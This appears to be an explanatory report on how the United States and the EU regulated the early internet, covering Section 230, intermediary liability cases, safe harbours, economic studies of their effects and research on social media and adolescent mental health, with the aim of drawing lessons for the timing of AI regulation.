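# What light-touch early internet regulation teaches about regulatory timing for advanced AI

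## What did governments decide about the early internet?

From the mid-1990s, the United States took a light-touch approach to regulating the internet, as did the European Union in part. This meant writing few rules specifically for online business, relying on markets and industry self-regulation, and limiting service providers' liability. The best-known example is Section 230, a 1996 US provision under which online services do not count as the publisher of what their users post. The internet was small then, with about 40 million users worldwide according to a federal appeals court in 1997. Social networks, review sites and online marketplaces later grew under these rules. In the current debate over when to regulate artificial intelligence, people cite the result both as a reason to wait and as a warning against waiting.

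Much of the policy concerned intermediaries, which are services such as internet providers, forums and search engines that carry or host what other people post or sell. Governments had to decide the extent of intermediary liability, a service's legal responsibility for harm its users do.

### Library or newspaper?

Under existing American defamation law for print, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as the person who first made it. This includes newspapers, whose editors choose what to print. But bookshops, libraries and newsstands are distributors, which are liable only if they knew or had reason to know of the defamation. Two New York courts disagreed about whether an online bulletin board is a library or a newspaper, a question Seltzer asks students in *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, course notes that reprint the two main early internet cases.

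In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge treated an online service as a distributor, like a library, rather than a publisher. CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 forums. One forum, managed by an outside company, carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism written by another outside company. The makers of a competing service sued over several items, including one that called their venture a "new start-up scam". CompuServe had no chance to read Rumorville before it went online, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that anyone there knew what the items said. The judge therefore dismissed the libel claim. He relied partly on a 1959 Supreme Court case, which reasoned that if booksellers were liable for every book, they would stock only those they had inspected, and the public would have less to read.

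In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court reached the opposite result. In October 1994 an unidentified user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud in a stock offering. Prodigy had at least two million subscribers, sold itself as a family service, and had compared itself in the press to a responsible newspaper. Its software screened posts for offensive language, and its "board leaders" enforced written guidelines and could delete messages. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand, but the judge held that its "conscious choice" to control content made it a publisher. He agreed with the CompuServe ruling and accepted that courts should generally treat bulletin boards like bookshops. He answered the objection that networks would now stop moderating by saying that the market might well pay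 them for the extra risk.

Together, the rulings made it safer to moderate nothing than to moderate imperfectly. *Twenty Years of Intermediary Immunity* (Kosseff, 2017) describes them as an incentive to take a hands-off approach to user content. But the legal basis for that incentive was weak. No appeals court had endorsed the Prodigy ruling, and *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (RCFP, 1995) reports that by November the brokerage had agreed to drop its $200 million suit and not to oppose Prodigy's effort to have the decision overturned. Congress was already working on a statute by then.

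### Section 230

Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote the provision in the summer of 1995. In *Section 230*, Cox (2022) recalls using both services and liking the modest level of order on Prodigy, which the court had just penalised. The pair also wanted to counter a bill from Senator James Exon that would make it a crime to post or transmit indecent material where minors could see it. The Senate had adopted Exon's bill by 84 votes to 16, and the House responded by passing the Cox–Wyden amendment by 420 votes to 4. Negotiators put both into the Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency rules the next year but left Section 230 in place.

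Cox has a personal stake in this account, but the official record supports its main point. The conference report on the bill, which Kosseff quotes, lists overruling the Prodigy decision as one of the section's specific purposes. The section's heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, also fits his account, since it is about removing material and doesn't mention leaving it up.

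The two main clauses do different jobs:

- Clause (c)(1) provides that no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.
- Clause (c)(2) protects a service that removes or restricts material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects the speech. It also covers those who supply filtering tools.

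Clause (c)(1) turned out to be the stronger of the two. The Congressional Research Service, in *Section 230* (2024), notes that courts have applied it to decisions to remove content as well as to carry it, and it contains no good-faith test. But it covers only content provided by someone else. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as its provider, so the clause does not protect a service that helps to write a libel.

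Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain claims and charges over sex trafficking. It preempts, or displaces, state laws that are inconsistent with it, so a state legislature cannot restore the liability that Congress removed.

### How the courts read it

In 1996, it was unclear how far clause (c)(1) went. *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the industry was unsure what the odd wording meant and was far more worried about going to jail under the indecency rules. The Fourth Circuit, an appeals court, answered the question in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a case with unusually ugly facts.

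Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) board for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran could not change the number because he ran a business from home. He called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post but refused to post a retraction. More posts followed. By the end of the month, Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and he received many death threats after a radio announcer read the advertisement on air.

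Zeran argued that Section 230 mentions publishers but not distributors, so the old rule that bookshops are liable for defamatory material they know about should still apply. AOL knew about the posts because he had reported them. The court disagreed. It held that defamation law treats a distributor as a type of publisher, so the immunity covers both. It also reasoned that if every complaint carried the risk of a lawsuit, a service would delete whatever people complained about, true or false. The service would also avoid looking for bad material, because knowing about it could make the service liable. And anyone who disliked a statement could threaten its host just by sending a notice.

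This went well beyond undoing the Prodigy decision. Even under the CompuServe ruling, which was friendlier to online services, a host that knew of a libel and left it up could be liable. *Zeran* removed that liability. A year later, a federal judge followed *Zeran* in a political staffer's suit against AOL, but remarked that it would seem "only fair" to hold the company at least to a distributor's standard. Other judges have since doubted that Congress intended such broad immunity. The Congressional Research Service quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote in 2020 that a modest reading of the text is "a far cry from what has prevailed in court". Most courts have nonetheless followed *Zeran*, and the modern internet developed under its reading of Section 230.

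### Safe harbours for copyright and in Europe

Congress treated copyright differently. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, so a host could still face claims over songs or pictures that its users copied. Goldman points out that moderation could count against the host, as proof that it could control what was on its servers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 dealt with part of this problem through a safe harbour, a rule that frees a service from liability if it meets stated conditions. The central condition is notice and takedown, which means that once a copyright owner reports an infringing copy, the host must remove it or lose its protection. The Fourth Circuit had called this kind of duty unworkable for defamation a year earlier.

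The European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) set conditions for exemptions from liability for unlawful content in general. As Barata summarises it in *Directive 2000/31/EC on Certain Legal Aspects of Information Society Services*, the directive exempts services that merely transmit data, cache it (keep temporary copies) or host it. A host keeps its exemption only while it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or information. Once it learns of any, Article 14 requires it to act "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access. Courts may still order a removal, and member states may not impose a general duty to monitor what users store or send.

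Suppose a user of a restaurant forum writes, falsely, that a named owner launders money. The forum does some moderation but missed the post. The owner writes to complain, and the forum does nothing. The outcome for the forum depends on which rule applies:

| Rule | Before the complaint | After it ignores the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Prodigy ruling (1995) | Can be liable as a publisher | Can be liable as a publisher |
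| CompuServe ruling (1991) | Not liable | Can be liable as a distributor |
| Section 230 after *Zeran* | Not liable | Not liable |
| EU directive | Not liable | Can lose its exemption; national defamation law then decides |

The owner can sue the author of the post under all four, if the author can be identified. If the post also included a photograph copied from the owner's website, an American forum could ignore the libel complaint but would have to act on the complaint about the photograph. The European forum has a harder decision, because a letter from the owner does not prove that a statement is false, and deleting the post is the easiest response. The Fourth Circuit feared this kind of over-removal. The European rule allows some of it, but it gives the owner a way to get the post taken down without first finding its author.

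### The 1997 Framework

Liability was one part of a wider programme. The rest is in the White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton administration issued on 1 July 1997. It has five principles:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where government has to be involved, it should support a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple" legal environment.
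4. Governments should recognise the internet's unique qualities, and should not assume that the rules for telephones and broadcasting fit it.
5. The legal framework should be consistent across borders.

*W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"* (Reagle, 1997) reprints the full text of the Framework with notes for the World Wide Web Consortium, the industry body that develops web standards. Two of the Framework's arguments are about timing. The first is that business models change so fast that rules "are likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". The second is for acting quickly on tariffs. The administration wanted a worldwide agreement to keep the internet free of them "before nations impose tariffs and before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". Officials advised waiting to regulate, but they wanted to secure the absence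 of regulation quickly because they expected early rules to be hard to remove.

They also chose their words with some care. The ninth draft of *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, dated December 1996, recommended case-by-case "supervision" of companies experimenting with electronic payments. The version published the next year recommended case-by-case "monitoring" of the experiments, with a warning that government action might prove necessary later.

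### Immunity, non-regulation and existing law

Light-touch regulation of the early internet was at least three different things, though people often describe it as one decision to leave the internet alone. Later arguments about credit and blame go wrong when they treat them as one.

Section 230 and the safe harbours granted immunity by removing or limiting claims that people could otherwise have brought, and this took legislation. If Congress had done nothing in 1996, judges would have kept deciding the liability of online services case by case, as they had begun to do in New York. The Fourth Circuit described the immunity as a "policy choice" not to deter harmful speech through lawsuits against intermediaries.

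The government declined to regulate some other areas, most clearly privacy. The White House said that companies should tell people what data they collect and give them a meaningful choice about its use, but it left industry to build "self-regulatory privacy regimes" and promised to work on whatever problems industry failed to solve. Congress did not pass a general privacy law afterwards. Section 230 has little to do with this, since collecting data on users is a company's own conduct. Europe protected hosts from liability and still regulated privacy. The directive that sheltered hosts left privacy to the EU's data protection laws of 1995 and 1997, which were "fully applicable" to online services.

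Much existing law applied to the internet throughout. Fraud laws covered websites, and the White House listed preventing fraud among the proper tasks of government, along with ensuring competition and protecting intellectual property. Federal criminal law and existing taxes stayed in force, although the administration opposed new taxes and Congress soon put a moratorium on some of them. In Europe, the directives on unfair contract terms, distance selling and misleading advertising all covered online sellers. Where harm occurred despite such laws, weak enforcement may be more to blame than any decision made in the 1990s.

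The remedies differ too. Narrowing an immunity allows lawsuits that it had blocked, while filling a gap in regulation takes a new statute and usually an agency to enforce it. Where the law already applies, enforcement may need only money and staff.

The same cases now appear in arguments about AI. A July article on chatbots and Section 230 (Quartz, 2026) opens with Prodigy and CompuServe. The larger question concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Legislators have to decide whether to impose new rules on its developers now, while much about the harms is uncertain, or to rely on existing law and the market until they know more. They may also be asked to shield developers from liability or to stop states from acting. Judging by the 1990s, these measures are also early commitments, even when their supporters call them restraint. Whether the internet's record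 favours waiting depends on what the light-touch rules caused, how hard they were to change once their effects were known, and whether AI is similar enough for any of this to apply.

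## How much of the internet's growth came from light-touch rules?

People who credit the rules of the 1990s with the internet's success often point to the gap between American and European technology companies. In *Commemorating 20 Years of Grade-A Internet Policy*, Hagemann (2017) wrote that the top 15 American technology firms had a market value of over $2.5 trillion, while Europe had long struggled with an innovation "deficit". He and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst he quotes, attribute the gap to the Clinton administration's light-touch approach. R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024) credits the same policies with a digital economy that made up 10% of US GDP in 2022, or $2.6 trillion, and adds that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American. It recommends the same approach to AI.

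Inserra (2026) makes a narrower claim in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Section 230 lets a small website get a lawsuit over a user's post dismissed early, usually at a cost of $15,000 to $40,000. Litigating the case in full can cost hundreds of thousands, so without Section 230 a start-up might settle even a case it would win.

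American firms clearly lead. But America and Europe differed in much besides internet law, so the lead alone does not show what caused it.

*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) uses the example of a venture capital firm in 2005 to explain how the law could have mattered so much. The firm is considering a start-up that lets people share photos and videos, which is less than a year old and has millions of users but is losing money. If courts could hold the start-up liable for what its users upload, or order it to check everything first, the investors could lose their whole stake. Chander argues that American law removed most of this risk by limiting intermediary liability and allowing flexible "fair use" exceptions to copyright. Weak privacy law then let the company earn money by targeting advertising with what it knew about its users.

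Chander's foreign examples come from countries with stricter rules. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers out of Japan because they feared that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal. In 2009 South Korea's Supreme Court held four web portals liable for defaming one man, and said such sites must delete slanderous posts even without a request from the victim. But the largest award was only about $5,700, and the defendants included Naver and Daum, two Korean companies that had grown large under Korean law. Chander replies that damages matter less than injunctions, because a single court order could make a platform too expensive to run.

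Chander, whose research Google helped fund, accepts that universities and venture capital help explain why Silicon Valley outdid other parts of the United States, but doubts that they explain why no other country produced an equivalent. They could, since countries also differ in their universities and capital markets, often by more than American regions do. His cases show that legal risk was higher abroad, but they cannot show how much investment it deterred.

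### Estimates of the effect of liability rules

In *Don't Shoot the Message Board*, Masnick (2019) tried to measure the effect by comparing investment under different liability rules. The Copia Institute, a think tank, published the study with NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses. Masnick concluded that Section 230 probably produced two to three times as much investment in internet platforms as the EU's more limited protection did.

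He based that figure on investment in web platforms between 2005 and 2007, which was four to six times higher in the United States than in the EU. American venture capital funds had raised about twice as much as European ones around 1999 and 2000, so he halved the ratio and attributed the rest to liability law. But that remainder also reflects any other reason investors might have had to prefer American platforms in particular. For example, a social network gains more than most businesses from a large home market with one language, because each new user makes it more useful to the others.

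Masnick also reported that American platforms were five times as likely as European ones to raise over $10 million, and nearly ten times as likely to raise over $100 million. These are ratios between numbers of firms, and his sample had more than twice as many American firms to begin with. The last column below corrects for this:

| Firms founded 2000–2014 | United States | Europe | Ratio of firm counts | Ratio of chances per firm |
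|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in sample | 27,538 | 12,381 | 2.2 | – |
| Raised over $10 million | 2,680 | 466 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Raised over $100 million | 410 | 47 | 8.7 | 3.9 |

An American firm was therefore about 2.6 times as likely to raise over $10 million. The law may also have affected how many firms existed, so the corrected figures could leave out part of its effect. The gaps are still large, but the figures don't separate the effect of liability law from the effects of market size or the supply of capital.

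Masnick's most interesting check is on music streaming, which falls under copyright rules that are similar in the US and Europe. If Section 230 explains the American lead, that lead should shrink in streaming. European streaming companies in fact raised more than American ones between 2000 and 2014, $900 million against just over $300 million. But the top European recipients were two companies, Spotify and Deezer. Both license their music from record companies, so rules about user uploads have little to do with their success.

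He found a similar pattern within the United States, where just under 28% of social media start-ups gave their investors a successful exit, compared with 7.6% of digital music start-ups. Inserra repeats these figures as evidence for Section 230. But the cost of music licences could explain much of the difference, and the social media companies were also slightly more likely to have shut down (10%, compared with 8.2% of the music companies).

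The biggest numbers in this debate come from a report that NERA Economic Consulting produced for the Internet Association, a trade group for online companies. The group's summary, *Eliminating Internet Safe Harbors Hurts The U.S. Economy* (2017), states that weakening Section 230 and the copyright safe harbour would, over ten years, eliminate 4.25 million US jobs and reduce GDP by nearly half a trillion dollars. NERA surveyed consumers about search engines and cloud storage, and estimated how much less people would use them if search carried more advertisements and storage cost more. It got a 10% fall in revenue, which it then applied to the entire internet sector, although the two services make up only 18% of it.

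The ten-year totals are ten times the yearly losses of 425,000 jobs and $44 billion. If the sector shrank once and stayed smaller, the jobs total would count each missing job ten times. The yearly $44 billion is also small compared with the claims it is used to support. It was about 0.2% of US GDP in 2017, and it is under 2% of the $2.6 trillion that R Street credits to the policies of the 1990s. However, NERA was estimating the cost of weakening protections for an established industry, and weakening them in 1998 could have had a greater effect on start-ups.

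In Fifth Era (2014), an investor survey, 78% said they would be deterred from funding sites for user-uploaded music or video if new anti-piracy rules raised the risk of liability for what users copied. Protect Innovation's *The Economics of SOPA and PROTECT IP*, a 2011 lobbying packet against two copyright bills, reported that making websites liable for unlicensed uploads would cut the number of interested investors by 81%. Investors had a stake in the outcome, and their survey answers may not match how they later invest.

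### The Cablevision ruling

The strongest evidence that legal risk affects investment comes from copyright. Cablevision, an American cable company, planned to let customers record television programmes on its own servers instead of on a box at home. Television and film companies sued, and a trial court ruled for them in 2007. In August 2008 an appeals court unexpectedly reversed the decision. The ruling reduced the legal risk of running any service that stores customers' copies of films or music, including much of cloud computing.

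Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. They collected venture capital investments in 243 cloud companies and compared the United States with the EU, where the ruling did not apply, before and after the decision. In simplified form, their model was:

Cloud share = β₀ + β₁(US) + β₂(After) + β₃(US × After) + controls

The cloud share is the proportion of a region's IT venture investment that went to cloud companies. β₁ measures the lasting difference between the two regions, β₂ the change over time that they shared, and β₃ the extra change in the United States after the ruling. β₃ came to 0.0257, which means that the cloud share rose by about 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in Europe. Across their models, Lerner and Rafert estimate the extra investment at between $728 million and about $1.3 billion over two and a half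 years. Masnick cites Lerner's research as showing $2 billion to $5 billion.

Several checks support the view that the ruling caused the rise in investment. Investment in internet companies as a whole did not rise in the same way. Among cloud companies, the effect was clear for those that rent out storage and computing power, whose customers might well store copyrighted files, but statistically insignificant for those that sell ready-made software, where the ruling should have mattered little. Investment also shifted towards New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states where the ruling was binding.

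Before the ruling, EU cloud companies together received an average of only $7 million in investment a quarter, compared with $131 million in America, so a few European deals could change the result. American cloud investment rose by about $54 million a quarter, or $540 million over the whole period, which is less than even the lowest estimate of the ruling's effect. The estimates are higher because they assume that cloud investment would otherwise have fallen along with other technology investment during the financial crisis.

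Lerner and Rafert also reported that court rulings against online video recorders reduced cloud investment in France and Germany, but only relative to the rest of the EU. French cloud companies had received no venture capital in the three years before the French ruling and received a little afterwards.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, helped pay for the study, but the study's design is much stronger than a plain comparison of two continents. It shows that a single court ruling on liability can move hundreds of millions of dollars into the businesses the ruling protects. The findings have no direct bearing on Section 230, which does not cover copyright.

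### The cost of Europe's privacy rules

Chander's argument also depends on privacy, which Congress mostly left to industry. Europe regulated it, which provides independent evidence of the heavier approach's downsides. Most of this evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data.

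*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, European start-ups closed fewer deals and raised less money than those elsewhere, and the effect was strongest for new companies, data businesses and those selling to consumers. The effect was much smaller between 2016 and 2018, when investors knew the law was coming but it did not yet apply. An early version of the study found 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. The data end in 2019, so they cannot show whether the fall lasted.

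Part of the fall came from American investors staying away. In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), Jia, Jin and colleagues found that investors moved towards start-ups closer to home. When Americans did invest in the EU, they relied more on deals led by a European investor, which made up for some of the loss.

The law also affected which products reached the market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half. The loss was not limited to apps that nobody wanted, since the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's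 Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users' benefit from apps, beyond what they pay for them, will be about a third lower in the long run. They do not put a value on the privacy that people gained, although the apps did become less intrusive.

Large companies may find rules like the GDPR easier to bear. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) found that shortly after the GDPR took effect, websites had cut their use of outside vendors for advertising, analytics and similar services by 15% for European visitors. Smaller vendors lost the most, and market concentration rose by 17%.

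The GDPR came too late to explain why Google and Facebook are American, and it also applies to American companies when they serve people in Europe. An earlier EU directive, from 2002, fits the period better. *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) used surveys of 3.3 million people to test whether online display advertisements made them more likely to say they would buy a product. After European countries restricted tracking under the directive, advertisements there became about 65% less effective relative to those elsewhere. The loss was greatest on general sites such as news, where the content gives advertisers few clues about the reader. A European start-up that relied on advertising would therefore have had a less effective product to sell, as Chander's argument predicts.

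### Other reasons for the American lead

Amazon, Yahoo and eBay started in 1994 or 1995, before Section 230 became law, so America already had some advantages, including its market. In the late 1990s an American website could reach about 270 million people, most of whom spoke English. The EU had more people, but they lived in 15 countries with 11 official languages. Masnick's own sample suggests that this mattered. More than a third of his European companies were in the United Kingdom, which had about an eighth of the EU's population. The United Kingdom followed the same EU directive as its neighbours, and English libel law was known for being friendly to claimants, so liability rules cannot explain why so many companies were there. The English language and London's financial markets might explain it, although start-up databases may also miss companies in other languages.

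Capital was also easier to find in America. Masnick acknowledges that Europe's venture capital industry began decades later and has always been smaller. Lerner and Rafert mention one cause of the American industry's growth that was unrelated to the internet. In the late 1970s, the US Department of Labor clarified its rules so that pension funds could invest in venture capital. They also note that many young European companies struggle to go public, which makes it harder for early investors to get their money back.

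Public money paid for much of the groundwork. The US Defense Department funded the ARPANET, the internet's main forerunner, and the National Science Foundation paid for the network that connected universities in the 1980s. The foundation also supported the Stanford research project that led to Google. *The Legal and Institutional Foundations of Silicon Valley's Technological Innovation* (Stone, 2021), a literature review, lists close ties with research universities among the main factors in the region's rise, along with its business culture. But public research was not enough by itself. The World Wide Web came from CERN, a publicly funded laboratory near Geneva, and most of the companies that grew rich from it were American.

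Of these explanations, telephone regulation is the hardest to reconcile with the view that light-touch rules drove the internet's growth. Most people in the 1990s reached the internet over telephone lines, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated closely. In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach their own equipment to the network, which later let them plug in modems. The FCC also required the dominant telephone company to offer its lines to independent data services on fair terms. From 1983 it exempted those services from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. Internet providers could therefore rent ordinary local lines, and most American households could stay online for hours for the price of one local call, while people in much of Europe paid by the minute.

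The Clinton administration warned against applying telephone rules to the internet. But online businesses could grow partly because regulators had stopped telephone companies from shutting them out or charging them heavily. If cheap, open access drove much of the internet's growth, some of that growth was due to regulation.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Masnick compared investment before and after legal changes in several countries. In India, the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on offensive online messages in 2015 and limited when hosts had to remove content. Investment in Indian start-ups rose from $15.4 billion in the three years before the ruling to $46.9 billion in the three years after. In Russia, investment fell as the government passed a series of laws against online platforms between 2012 and 2014. But the Indian figures cover all start-ups, including many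 that host nothing for users, and Russia also faced Western sanctions and a collapse in the oil price in 2014, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the law. In Argentina, the Supreme Court protected search engines in 2014, but the country's two main venture capital firms did not noticeably increase their investments. Masnick infers that legal protection may do little where there isn't already a strong start-up community.

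A better test would compare businesses that depend on a liability rule with similar businesses that do not, before and after the rule changes. Lerner and Rafert did roughly this for copyright. This test would be very hard to run for the introduction of Section 230. The law took effect nationwide when the commercial web was only a few years old, so researchers have almost no earlier period, and no unaffected states, to use for comparison.

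Researchers could also compare places that have similar markets but different rules. Canada is a good candidate because it is close to American investors and mostly English-speaking, but for years it had no equivalent of Section 230 for defamation. If Canadian platforms that host users' posts lagged further behind their American counterparts than other Canadian software companies did, that would suggest liability law made a difference. None of the studies here makes this comparison. China would be harder for Chander to explain. Its government holds platforms responsible for what users post, and the country still produced Tencent and Alibaba, though it also kept out many of their foreign rivals.

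The answer also depends on what Section 230 is compared with. If the Prodigy ruling had stood, many forums might have closed or stopped moderating, so the effect of Section 230 could be very large by that comparison. Compared with a conditional safe harbour like the EU's, it is probably much smaller. According to Masnick, Copenhagen Economics' *Online Intermediaries* (2012), commissioned by a trade group, the European Digital Media Association, found that businesses relying on the directive's protections contributed €430 billion to GDP. That figure measures the size of the sector, not the effect of the law, but it suggests that intermediaries could do a great deal of business in Europe under conditional protection. Masnick also reports that Oxera's *The economic impact of safe harbours on Internet intermediary start-ups* (2015), a study for Google, found that start-ups did better where liability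 rules were both strong and clear. Clear conditions may therefore provide some of the same benefit as complete immunity.

The rules probably affected which companies formed and where. The Cablevision study shows that investors responded to a change in legal risk, and the GDPR studies show fewer new apps and less funding for young data companies. Light-touch rules very likely helped businesses that relied on users' posts and personal data, especially when they were small.

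There is much less evidence that the rules caused a large part of the internet's total growth. Google and Facebook operated for years under the EU's liability rules and still became dominant in Europe. Europeans got most of the services Americans did, even though the companies and their profits were outside Europe. Immunity may have made those services appear sooner or in greater variety, but no study has measured this.

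More investment is not always better. Ellig, commenting on a federal proposal to narrow Section 230, pointed out that extra start-ups are a benefit only if there would otherwise have been too few of them. Lerner and Rafert likewise say that their results cannot show whether society gained, since the Cablevision ruling may have discouraged people from making new films and programmes. Section 230 raises the same problem, because a business looks like a better investment when other people bear some of the harm that comes from it. AOL, for example, did not have to compensate Kenneth Zeran for the weeks of threatening calls he received.

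## Which harms followed, and how far did the rules cause them?

Critics of the light-touch rules blame them for many later harms, including depression among teenagers, the sharing of intimate photographs without consent and the mass collection of personal data. To support that claim, they have to show that the harm is real and that different early rules would have prevented it. The evidence can be much stronger for one of these points than for the other. Companies clearly collect huge amounts of personal data, for example, but Section 230 has little to do with it.

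### Adolescent mental health

Depression, self-harm and suicide have increased among American teenagers since about 2012. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that social media harms enough young people to affect the national figures. They draw on surveys, company documents and experiments. Comparing heavy users with light users cannot show whether social media causes the harm, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

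Facebook's early expansion allows a better comparison because the site reached colleges in stages, starting with Harvard in February 2004, before it opened to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. This removes the effect of permanent differences between colleges and of national trends, but it assumes that mental health in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

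After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. This is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and corresponds to a rise in depression of two percentage points from a base of 25%. Facebook had a larger effect on students who lived off campus or belonged to no fraternity or sorority, and it changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that Facebook led students to compare their social lives unfavourably with other people's. But they studied college students, who reported their own symptoms, and Facebook did not yet have a news feed.

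In later experiments, researchers paid people to leave social media temporarily. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found that people who gave up Facebook for four weeks reported higher wellbeing. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid a random 27% of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested.

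The Facebook effect seemed to come mostly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. All participants were adults. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the result does not show the effect of using a phone less. Meta, which owns both services, took part in the research, but the independent academics had final say over the analysis and text.

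Sceptics such as the psychologists Candice Odgers and Andrew Przybylski point to small effects like these. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) summarises their argument: if social media were the main cause of such a steep decline, researchers should find much larger effects. On a similar index, young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, about nine times the Instagram effect.

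Felton replies that the experiments measure the effects of a few weeks without social media, often on people who have used it for years. Such a short break may not undo habits that began in early adolescence. The participants' friends also stay online, so a teenager who quits alone may miss invitations. That would not happen at a school where nobody used social media, so randomly assigning whole schools would be a better test.

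The Facebook study partly meets this objection, since it measured what happened when whole colleges joined. The effect it found is larger than those in the 2020 election experiment, but still modest. Braghieri and colleagues calculate, on what they call "relatively strong assumptions", that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. If that is roughly right, Facebook was an important cause, but other causes explain most of the rise.

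Newer studies conflict partly because some measure time spent on social media and others measure compulsive use. Pedro (2026), in *Does Time on Social Media Predict Later Mental Health?*, describes a Swedish study of more than 3,000 fifteen-year-olds in which self-reported time on social media did not independently predict anxiety or depression five years later. Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, find only a weak link with time spent. Compulsive use may matter more. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports on a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. Addiction-like use and depressive symptoms reinforced each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but the study found no such cycle for anxiety.

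The 2025 meta-analysis *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* pooled randomised trials and found that cutting back reduced symptoms by about 0.28 standard deviations, several times the effect in the large deactivation experiment. But people who know they are cutting back may report feeling better because they expect to. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having the comparison group deactivate too, though only for a week.

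Most reviews are cautious. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews of reviews have found only small associations. Ferguson (2026), a psychologist, goes further in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, saying that time online has "basically zero" predictive value after allowing for personality, family and school. Ferguson also thinks recent jury verdicts over social media lack good scientific support.

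A small average effect can still matter when almost every teenager uses social media. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* (2026), a study of pupils in Bradford, England, estimates that a limit of three hours a day could prevent up to 13 cases of serious anxiety and depression symptoms per school, if the link is causal. Social media probably harms some young people, particularly girls and those who use it compulsively, but it is much less certain how much of the national decline in young people's mental health it caused.

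Even if that share is large, Section 230 is an unlikely cause. The students in the Facebook study apparently felt worse because they saw other people enjoying themselves. Photographs of a party are lawful, so neither the CompuServe ruling nor the EU directive would have given a host a reason to remove them.

International comparisons also count against blaming Section 230's immunity. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026 complex global picture of social media and happiness* (2026) reports that young people's wellbeing fell most in English-speaking countries, particularly the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, although people elsewhere used social media about as much. Of these four countries, only the United States had such broad immunity when social media spread. But American companies designed the main services in all four, so American law could still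 have affected what teenagers abroad used.

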